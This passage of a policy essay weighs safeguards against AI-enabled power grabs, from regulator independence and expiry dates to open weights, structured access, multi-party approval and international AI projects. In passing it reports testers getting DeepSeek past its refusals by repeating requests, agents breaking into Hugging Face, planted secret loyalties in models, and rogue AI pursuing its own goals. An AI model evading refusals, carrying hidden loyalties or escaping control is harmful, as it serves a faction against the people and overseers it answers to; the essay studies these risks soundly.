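Current rules address narrower problems. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers how people use a weapon but barely addresses how many people must agree before an army of such weapons is deployed. A defence secretary can also rewrite it without asking Congress, because it is department policy.

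The EU's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only for purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve the use first. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, so a government that wanted to identify protesters might give the job to its security service instead of the police.

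A stronger rule would apply to the data no matter who holds it. Any agency that wanted to search a city's cameras for a particular person would need a judge's permission, and an inspector outside the agency would receive a log of the search. The FBI's experience suggests that the number of searches can fall quickly once staff expect someone to check them.

### Keeping the overseers independent

The cooling-off periods that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for former regulators would make a company's unspoken job offer less tempting. They would also make an official's knowledge of the company's unreleased models less useful, because the company will have replaced those models several times after two years. But an engineer who has to stay out of the industry for two years falls behind, and many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms. A government could pay people during the waiting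 period, or let them teach or work for an independent laboratory.

Regulators can also rotate their staff. An examiner who spends years with one developer may come to share its view of what is safe. Reassigning the examiner to a competitor after 18 months leaves less time to make friends and lets the examiner compare how the two companies work. But the regulator loses some knowledge of each company with every move, and rotation does little if all the companies want the same lenient rule.

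University researchers and government laboratories could help with that problem by repeating a regulator's tests and publishing any disagreements. But if AI companies fund their research or give them free access to models, these experts also have a reason to avoid criticizing the companies.

These remedies are all designed for capture by industry. A president can also capture a regulator by filling it with loyalists, and cooling-off periods won't help because the loyalists aren't looking for jobs at AI companies. Fixed terms, members from more than one party, and appointments that the legislature must confirm are better suited to this danger.

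### Private regulators

A government that never holds the power to block a model can't abuse it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies do most of the work of regulation:

1. The government authorises several private bodies and oversees them.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them.
3. The body checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands.
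4. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for that harm.

The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice politically. He would also regulate companies instead of individual models, partly because developers now update their models almost every week. His framework would therefore cover models a company uses only internally, as well as its business practices.

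The scheme gives officials less power over a company than licensing does. A developer that loses a licence has to stop selling its models. Under the scheme, if a minister pressures a body into withdrawing a developer's certificate, the developer can apply to another body or keep selling without a certificate, at the risk of expensive lawsuits.

However, when developers choose their own regulator, they can choose a lenient one. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that issued mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and many securities with top ratings later failed. An AI regulator known for strictness could likewise lose customers. Ball recognises this danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards. The obvious one is for the government to withdraw authorisation from careless regulators, but officials who can close a regulator can also threaten it. Determined officials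 could threaten all of them, although this would be harder to hide than privately pressuring one.

Participation in Ball's proposal is voluntary, so a reckless developer with little fear of lawsuits could stay out. Ball accepts that governance won't bring complete control and aims for "a modicum of order". His proposal also doesn't regulate the state's own conduct. A private body might certify that a developer is careful, but it would have no authority over how an army or police force uses the developer's models.

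### What if the government ignores the rules?

A leader willing to use AI to stay in power may also be willing to break laws against doing so. How well each safeguard works depends on whose cooperation the leader needs to bypass it.

Principles and internal directives are the weakest checks, because the executive that wrote them can rewrite them. Duties to publish are only a little stronger. Homeland Security Newswire's commentary accuses the government of breaking the law by withholding the March ruling on Section 702. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rulings often appear several months late with parts blacked out, so the delay may have an ordinary explanation. Either way, the public went without the ruling for months while Congress debated whether to renew Section 702.

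Courts can't force a president to obey, but their rulings affect everyone whose help the president needs. When a judge rules that an order is unlawful, a cloud company or an army officer has a good reason to refuse it and some protection for doing so. This check weakens as AI replaces people, because a robot that follows only its commander will carry out the order even if a court has ruled it unlawful.

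Expiry dates work better, because the executive has to win a vote to keep its power. Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing to renew it before the new Congress met. The surveillance continued after June because the court had authorised it in March for a year, and the law lets existing orders run their course. Six days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen had urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An AI law with an expiry date should therefore also end existing orders on that date and bar the government from using an older power to replace the one that lapsed.

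Section 702 also protected communications companies from lawsuits when they helped the government. Commentators thought some companies might refuse to cooperate after the repeal, though the protection continues for existing orders. Legislators could use the same incentive with AI by protecting suppliers only while the government uses their systems lawfully. A company that helped with an illegal surveillance programme would then risk ruinous lawsuits, so its lawyers would have a reason to ask early whether the programme was legal.

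Safeguards built into how the state is organised are the most likely to survive. A president can cancel a policy on military AI in a day, but replacing four suppliers with one, or rebuilding a command system that needs several officers' consent, would take months and alert many people. Forethought adds that other powerful people would resist a leader's removal of such arrangements because they would lose influence. It also expects safeguards that barely slow anyone's work to last longer, because a leader has less excuse for dropping them.

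Leicht describes a cruder restraint on the government, which can't easily destroy the leading AI companies because it needs them for its strategic advantage and for the stock market. But he expects the companies to accept a great deal of government control to stay competitive. This mutual dependence may prevent open conflict between the government and the companies without protecting anyone else.

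None of these arrangements would stop a leader who already had an obedient robot army. Forethought therefore wants the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and wants governments to start preparing now.

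## Would wider access be safer than guarded access?

Audits, courts and expiry dates are meant to restrain the few people who control dangerous AI. Another approach is to give many more people access, so that nobody has an advantage worth abusing. On 24 July 2026, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an alliance of technology companies urged US policymakers to keep this option open by avoiding premature restrictions on open-weight models and helping start-ups and researchers get computing power.

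The alliance began with 25 members and had more than 270 by 3 August, according to Truthout. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not. The trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American officials were reportedly considering whether to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

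### The case for spreading access

Forethought's coup scenarios mostly depend on one group having far better AI than anyone else. If opposition parties, newspapers and city governments could run models about as good as the president's, they could look for flaws in the government's software or check the forecasts behind an emergency decree.

Wider access also lets outsiders inspect the models. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, needs model weights for some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But weights alone don't show how a developer made a model. Truthout notes that most open-weight releases leave out the complete training code and the details of the training data. An inspector looking for a secret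 loyalty would want both, since checking training data has exposed planted loyalties better than questioning the finished model has.

Finally, open weights leave no single party in control of access. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides. When Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June to comply with the Commerce Department's order, its customers had no copies of their own to run.

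The signatories add that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

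Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers, so all four profit no matter who built the model. Anthropic sells access to closed models.

### The case against

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. AISI adds that the developer can no longer monitor users or ban the dangerous ones.

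DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times, without having to train away its refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without any resistance.

Open-weight models are also cheap to misuse. In AISI's longer tests, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got equally far. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

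Amodei answered the companies in a statement published by Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning the whole category. But he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a pandemic virus using widely available materials, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case.

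Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly did not cover open models when The Next Web examined the reviews. Mandatory tests could still amount to a ban on the most capable open models, because a model that passes only because its developer can monitor users would fail as an open-weight release. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and he accepts that testing would work only if China took part.

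### A break-even calculation

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 1,000 organisations hold a dangerous AI system, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster through malice or carelessness. A government could instead restrict the system to three holders. Assume these three never cause a disaster, but each has a 1% chance per year of using it to seize power.

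Wide access: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 expected disaster a year

Guarded access: 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 expected seizures of power a year

Break-even: 1 ÷ 0.03 = about 33

Guarded access is therefore worse only if a seizure of power is more than about 33 times as bad as a disaster. The figure of one disaster a year is an average. If the holders act independently, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 63%, and some years would have several.

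The break-even figure is the number of disasters guarding access prevents divided by the number of seizures it adds. Each row below is the original example with the stated change.

| Changed assumption | Disasters prevented per year | Seizures added per year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.03 | 33 |
| Each of the 1,000 holders has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
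| 10,000 organisations would have access instead of 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 333 |
| One guarded holder has no rivals and a 10% chance of seizing power | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| The three guarded holders watch one another, which halves the chance of a seizure | 1 | 0.015 | 67 |
| Wide access still leaves 0.02 expected seizures a year | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| The system leaks to all 1,000 organisations in one year out of five | 0.8 | 0.03 | 27 |
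| Everyone gets an equivalent system after six months | 0.5 | 0.03 | 17 |
| As above, but defenders use the delay to cut each holder's chance of causing a disaster to 0.02% | 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 |

Rivals' ability to check each other can support either policy. The original example assumes that wide access removes all danger of a seizure. This is generous to wide access, because the three companies could publish one model while keeping a better one. If publication did not reduce that danger at all, guarding would always be better. But if guarding led a government to merge the three holders into one, no rival would be left to check it, and the break-even figure would fall.

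Leaks weaken the case for guarding because the public faces some of the disasters anyway. The last three rows assume that the danger of a seizure lasts all year, because the guarded holders keep getting newer systems. If a leak immediately ended their advantage, that danger would fall too, and the break-even figure would change less.

A seizure of power does more harm if the regime becomes locked in. Suppose each year under an AI-backed dictatorship does as much harm as one disaster. If voters and courts remove the dictator after five years, the seizure is five times as bad as a disaster, and guarded access is still better than wider access. If AI surveillance keeps the regime in place for 50 years, guarded access is worse. The small yearly chance of a seizure also adds up, and over 20 years the chance of at least one among the three holders would reach about 45%. But a disaster can be permanent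 too, and a pandemic that killed most of humanity could be worse than a long dictatorship.

Nobody has measured the chance that a typical holder causes a disaster, and a tenfold change in that chance moves the break-even figure tenfold. The chance must also differ greatly between a model that drafts contracts and one that designs viruses, so someone could reasonably support open weights for the first and tight control of the second.

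### How far behind are open-weight models?

The example's delay of about six months is close to what researchers measured in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was an average of three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

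AISI tested only hacking and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

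In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch and AISI used different tests and compared different models, so their different results don't establish whether open models are catching up.

The true lag may be longer than four months. Epoch's index has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so a gap of 8 points represents more than six months of progress. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap if hosting companies run the open models badly. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American tests but was far behind the leading American models. AISI cautions that its own figure doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos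 Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

An American ban on publishing weights would not stop GLM, DeepSeek or Kimi, because their developers are Chinese. Competitors can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, and he wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Microsoft and its fellow signatories defend distillation as a common technique and would use targeted laws against unlawful copying. A developer can limit distillation by restricting who uses its model, but this gives the remaining users more privileged access.

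### Letting defenders go first

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before criminals get similar ones without safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted releases to security teams in 2026 had the same purpose.

In the example with invented numbers, a six-month delay prevents only half a disaster a year if defenders don't use the time, but 0.9 if they use it to make the system less dangerous. Most of the extra benefit comes after the delay, when everyone has the system but fewer attacks succeed.

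Giving defenders a head start suits software because its makers can often repair a flaw within weeks. But if a hospital needs a year to replace its old equipment, a lead of four to seven months won't protect it. A head start also does less against biological weapons if Amodei is right that defences take years to build. Someone must also decide who counts as a defender. The chosen firms learn about flaws in other people's systems before the owners do, so they need supervision, and whoever chooses them should publish the criteria.

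### Will the largest models lose their advantage?

If better technology keeps making AI cheaper, both the benefits and dangers of guarded access may be temporary. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the lead of very expensive models will shrink even if their developers keep increasing spending exponentially.

They measure a model's quality by its loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts text. They use a published formula that relates loss to C, the amount of computation used in training:

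Loss = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of computation can reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so developers get less improvement for each additional dollar.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers who both start with $1,000 to spend on training. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit as chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better methods make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. These figures give the following gap in loss between the two models:

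- At the start: 0
- After 3.3 years: 0.20, the largest gap
- After 10 years: 0.09
- After 20 years: 0.01

By the tenth year, the larger developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the smaller one, but its advantage is less than half what it was at its peak. With an older formula, the advantage would take about ten years to peak. In this theory, people who only want to run a model catch up sooner, because the cost of running one falls faster than the cost of training one.

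The evidence is mixed. By 2025, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models of any price on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by size, the gap seemed steady or growing. Epoch's lag figures can't resolve this because the leading open-weight models come from well-funded companies, not developers with tiny budgets.

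Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their theory applies to every kind of training. It assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure what happens when models learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data. They accept that small differences in loss can sometimes mean large differences in ability, especially in contests, where a slightly better player may win almost every time. A struggle for political power is a contest, so a shrinking lead in text prediction might still let one side win.

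If the theory holds, governments have what Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window", a period in which only a few organisations have the strongest models. Those organisations can use it to develop safety procedures before the models become common, but also to accumulate power. Limits on computation would become less effective after the window closes. The damage could last longer than the window, because a group that seized power during it could keep that power even after cheaper models became as capable.

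### Can people use a model without possessing it?

Structured access is a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes it as a controlled interaction that prevents people from using an AI system harmfully, or from changing or copying it to get around the restrictions. He compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. Laboratories that make DNA to order do something similar when they screen each order for sequences that could help someone build a biological weapon.

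Shevlane argues that developers can't solve the problem by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot called DialoGPT that often gave offensive answers, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot did nothing unless users found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. By contrast, OpenAI offered its GPT-3 model through a service, so the company could approve some uses, forbid others such as spam, watch for violations and change the rules later.

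He acknowledges an "obvious criticism" of structured access, that it centralises power in the hands of AI developers. They may make bad decisions about who gets which abilities, particularly if they profit from selling them, and they may not have to answer to anyone. He gives several replies.

Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access and require developers to let outside researchers study their models. This would restrain developers but give officials the powers over access that worry Patel and the Cato Institute. Shevlane also suggests a central service that would host many developers' models and decide who may use them. It would make consistent decisions, but anyone who captured it would control access to all the models.

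Shevlane also questions whether publishing a model spreads power at all. Someone who downloads it can use it but gains no say over how other people use it. Even if all of a town's residents can download a surveillance system, they can't stop the police from using it on them. He thinks only shared decisions about the technology would give them that power. This is a strong objection to calling open weights democratic, though a resident who can run a model privately depends less on the company that made it.

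Finally, Shevlane doubts that people with little power benefit most from powerful tools. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the power to arrest people would still belong to the police. Similarly, an employee with access to AI can't simply use it to monitor the boss. He adds that developers could refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government may punish such a refusal, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't effectively refuse anyone.

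The handcuffs example applies better to surveillance than to inspection. A newspaper can test whether a ministry's model favours the governing party without having a police force, but only if it has enough access to run the tests.

### Who should get which kind of access?

Later researchers have tried to replace the choice between open and closed with more specific decisions. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides each decision into which part of the model people can reach, what they may do with it and who they are. People might have access to the weights, the training data or only the model's answers. They might be allowed to ask questions, inspect the model's internal workings or train it further. They could be company staff, officials, auditors, business partners, researchers or members of the public.

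A developer could let the public ask the model questions, let a hospital train it further on medical records without taking a copy of the model, and let auditors examine the weights on the developer's own computers. The developer could later withdraw any of this access if it proved dangerous. Kembery and colleagues prefer such reversible arrangements where they serve the same purpose as publishing the model.

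They warn that access can be too restricted as well as too loose, and that too much restriction can delay safety research, deprive people of useful applications and lead to abuse of regulatory power. They complain that most research has focused on public access to model weights and neglected company insiders and governments, which are best placed to use privileged access to gain power. They also found little evidence about how much each kind of access helps or harms.

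They therefore recommend that evaluators test how dangerous a model is under each kind of access. Companies would publish policies that state when they will extend, reduce or refuse access, and governments might later require good practice.

Independent auditors may provide much of the benefit of outside scrutiny without publication of the weights, if they can see what they need. In the example with invented numbers, suppose the three guarded holders let 20 independent auditors examine the system. If each auditor is as risky as any of the 1,000 organisations, this adds 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 expected disasters a year. If the audits halve the danger of a seizure, they remove 0.015 expected seizures a year. The audits are then worthwhile if a seizure is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a disaster, whereas opening access to all 1,000 organisations is worthwhile only if a seizure is more than 33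 times as bad.

### Slowing the frontier

Four days after the companies published their appeal for open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

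The employees warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

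The two letters are compatible, and OpenAI backed both. The companies' letter is about who may have AI models, and the employees' letter is about how quickly the best ones improve. If every frontier developer slowed down, open-weight models could catch up, leaving insiders with less of an advantage over everyone else. This would make it harder for a small group to seize power, but it would also give criminals models closer to the frontier, unless the slowdown covered open-weight developers too. Whoever could order a slowdown could also use that power to hold back a rival.

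If only one country slowed down, however, defenders could lose preparation time. If American companies paused for six months and Chinese developers continued, the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in hacking, which gives defenders that time, could disappear.

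## Can control be shared among several countries or institutions?

A government that won't slow down alone might do so if its rivals accepted the same limits. An official who wants to abuse a model can do little if using it requires the consent of people who would refuse. Researchers have designed several ways to share control of advanced AI. In some designs, the members build one system together and no member may use it alone. In others, each member has a system about as good as everyone else's, so if one member abuses its own system, the others have the means to resist.

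### How many people should have to agree?

A multi-party approval rule requires several independent people or bodies to consent to an action. It can fail because enough of them agree to an abuse or refuse a legitimate action.

Suppose five custodians guard a powerful model. Each has a 10% chance of joining an abuse that somebody proposes, and a 10% chance of refusing a proper action, such as using the model to repair a hospital's software. If any one custodian may act alone, an abuse is possible unless all five decline:

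1 − 0.9⁵ = about 41%

If three must agree, an abuse needs exactly three, four or five willing custodians. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, and five ways to choose four:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = about 0.9%

| Custodians who must agree | Chance that an abuse is possible | Chance of deadlock over a proper action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
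| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single custodian acting alone would have a 10% chance of each failure, so requiring three of five custodians to approve cuts both chances by a factor of about 12. The best number of approvals depends on the action. A legislature might require four before military robots enter the capital, but let any one custodian order them out.

These figures assume that the custodians decide independently. If a president appoints three of the five and they always do as he wishes, he can supply all three required approvals. The chances of abuse and deadlock both return to 10%, as if he were the only custodian. Requiring four approvals would reduce the chance of abuse to 1.9%, because he would also need the approval of one of the other two. However, a proper action would fail 10.9% of the time.

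Custodians who normally decide independently may also panic together. Suppose each of five custodians has a 60% chance of approving an abuse during a national emergency and a 7.4% chance at other times. If one decision in 20 comes during an emergency, each custodian's average is still 10%, but the chance that at least three approve is 3.8%, up from 0.9% if they always decided independently. Relying on the same intelligence report or AI adviser could have a similar effect.

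Custodians in different countries should be more independent than officials in one government, since no single leader appoints them all. But allies share intelligence, and some rely on the same country for protection.

### A network of laboratories

In a 2023 essay, Bengio warned that licensing could concentrate power and proposed that several democracies set up laboratories to build defensive AI. The laboratories would protect people from rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. They would be non-profit and independent of governments, but mostly publicly funded.

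The laboratories would share their defences with one another but keep them secret from outsiders, because attackers could otherwise design ways around them. They would treat discoveries that made AI more capable the same way. They would pass on safe applications, such as those in medicine, to universities and companies. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. Bengio would link it to a global body such as the United Nations, partly to prevent a few rich countries from holding all the power.

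The rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. Governments would negotiate the funding together, so none could quietly attach conditions that served its own interests.

Sharing control is also meant to protect the members from one another. If one country's democracy collapsed, the others would still have AI of comparable strength. If one laboratory lost control of a system, that system would face several others at least as capable.

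But a new dictator would keep everything the network had shared up to that day. The other members could stop sharing, and the balance would then depend on who improved faster, which depends heavily on chips. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A small member that turned authoritarian would probably fall behind, but if the United States turned authoritarian, the other members might fall behind instead.

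Equal AI capability among members also does more to stop a government from threatening its neighbours than from oppressing its own people. If France had a good model, that would not stop another member from using its own model to find dissidents at home.

The laboratories would find it hard to stay independent, because they would work closely with their countries' security agencies and the public could not inspect their secret research. Bengio calls for a governance structure that prevents capture by companies or governments, but he does not say who would appoint the laboratories' directors. If the laboratories share methods, a hidden flaw could also spread to all of them. Bengio wants them to pursue different approaches, which would reduce that danger.

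In his December 2025 essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio distinguished three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. He argued that countries must manage advanced AI as a global public good.

Bengio also worked with Abecassis and others on the *Blueprint*, which proposes that mid-sized powers build competitive models together. Otherwise, it argues, they must either depend on American or Chinese AI, whose owners could withhold the best abilities, or use little AI and grow weaker. The *Blueprint* notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of them have already moved to American companies, so the project could not count on recruiting all 87. Countries other than the United States and China together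 have only about 10% of the computing power, and the *Blueprint* accepts that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

### Four institutions modelled on nuclear control

Belfield would share control through institutions similar to those that govern nuclear energy. His proposal, written in 2024 and released in July 2025, has four parts:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they might need a risk assessment and official approval, along with security checks, data-centre audits and tests before release.
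2. **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would set common standards, check that members follow them and help to spread the benefits.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would stop members from selling large numbers of the best chips to countries that fail the agency's checks.
4. **An allied public-private project.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would train the largest models together.

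Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The nuclear agency took 13 years from its founding to agree on model rules for inspections. He also thinks the AI agency would probably start without China, so it would inspect only one side of the main rivalry.

The chip agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips, which might need reports from only six companies. Later chips could have built-in controls. One control would slow or stop a chip unless an outside authority kept renewing a digital permit. Another would prevent a training run from starting until every party had approved it. Because approval must be unanimous, this second control would block 41% of proper training runs in the example with five custodians.

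Belfield models this approach on the American-led programme that developed the F-35 fighter. He ranks the allied project above a purely private or national one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. Allies and companies would want to be informed and consulted, which he argues would make a reckless or secret decision harder.

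But he expects the US government to make the final decisions. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. If allies can object to an action but can't stop it, the US is still the only custodian that must agree.

Allies could threaten to leave, though this would be less effective once the project had a powerful model. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, had no part in its decisions, and could not get access to the bomb after the war. Allies might have more leverage over an AI project, because a model soon becomes outdated and the project would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea for the next generation of chips.

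If the project went well, chipmakers could give it priority or even sell their best chips only to it, and the remaining private and national projects could join. Belfield would still allow private development, but developers that stayed out could only train smaller models or build on models trained by others. He acknowledges that this would be "a concentration of power", reducing perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. He wants oversight by Congress and the courts, and argues that rising costs are concentrating power anyway. But four competing companies each have the skill and the motive to expose the others' misconduct, and a merger would remove that check.

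### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this choice in more detail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

With a single project, Western companies would stop racing one another and might take safety more seriously. The project could also pool their chips and lengthen the American lead over China, giving the United States more time to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. One project might also be easier for a government to protect from spies.

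Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. China might merge its own developers in response and try harder to steal the single project's work. A president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. Regulators could restrain a race between separate companies, and competition can encourage companies to make their products safer and look for faults in their rivals' products.

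Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A company has to sell access to good models or lose customers to a competitor, whereas a single project could keep its best models to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in its models. The project would be closer to the government, since a president has time to get involved in one project but not in many. Its designers could add checks and balances, but officials could later abandon them without losing business to a rival.

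Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good. This conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals is below 10%. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is much more likely, and that a merger would help prevent it, could accept most of the same reasoning and still favour a single project. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

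Forethought suggests a compromise in which the central project does only safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would keep the project out of most markets, but its staff would still have the newest model before anyone else.

Another option is to keep several projects and limit how far ahead the leader can get. Forethought proposes requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a leading developer's effective computation rises about 14-fold a year, so the models sold would be about ten months behind the leader's best.

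### A treaty with weighted votes

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a more recent draft, proposes giving members formal votes. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments created to run communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier AI outside the project without its permission.

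The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. The treaty would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what limits to set on its principles, would need two-thirds of the votes:

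52% + 15% = 67%

This is just over two-thirds, so the United States would need support from newer members if even one other founder voted against it. With 52%, the United States could block any major decision.

However, companies that bought shares would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, which is enough to make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty text omits that condition.

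As technical safeguards, the plan would also put half the computing power outside the United States and give leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. If each of the nine founders could use the switches alone, and each had a 10% chance of doing so without good reason, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 61%. Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse this arrangement, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

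The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part of them. Known methods for splitting a secret let a chosen number of holders rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. For the stored copy, this mathematically enforces the rule that several parties must act together. But a data centre needs the complete weights to run the model, so its operators might be able to copy them unless the hardware prevented it.

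Forethought tentatively favours an international project, in a draft whose author has since become more hesitant. The case for a monopoly is strongest if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes what it calls a speculative scenario, in which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next for the whole world. If progress is slower, rivals have time to catch up, and governments have less reason to create a monopoly.

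### Could control of computing power lead to dictatorship?

Belfield's and Forethought's plans would both pressure countries by controlling their chip supply. Critics argue that strict worldwide control of computing power could itself produce lasting authoritarian rule.

They reject the comparison with uranium, which has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch a power station without watching the people who use its electricity. AI chips do all kinds of scientific, commercial and private work, and nobody has found a way to detect the dangerous uses without intruding on the rest. So a strict regime would have to monitor much ordinary activity. Whoever ran it could also decide which companies and countries got computing power, and this would matter more as economies came to depend on AI. If the regime began while democracy was already weakening, its leaders could use it to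 cut off their opponents and stay in power.

The controls could become harder to remove the longer they lasted, as in Leicht's self-sustaining lockdown. The argument is weaker against milder measures, such as identity checks on large customers.

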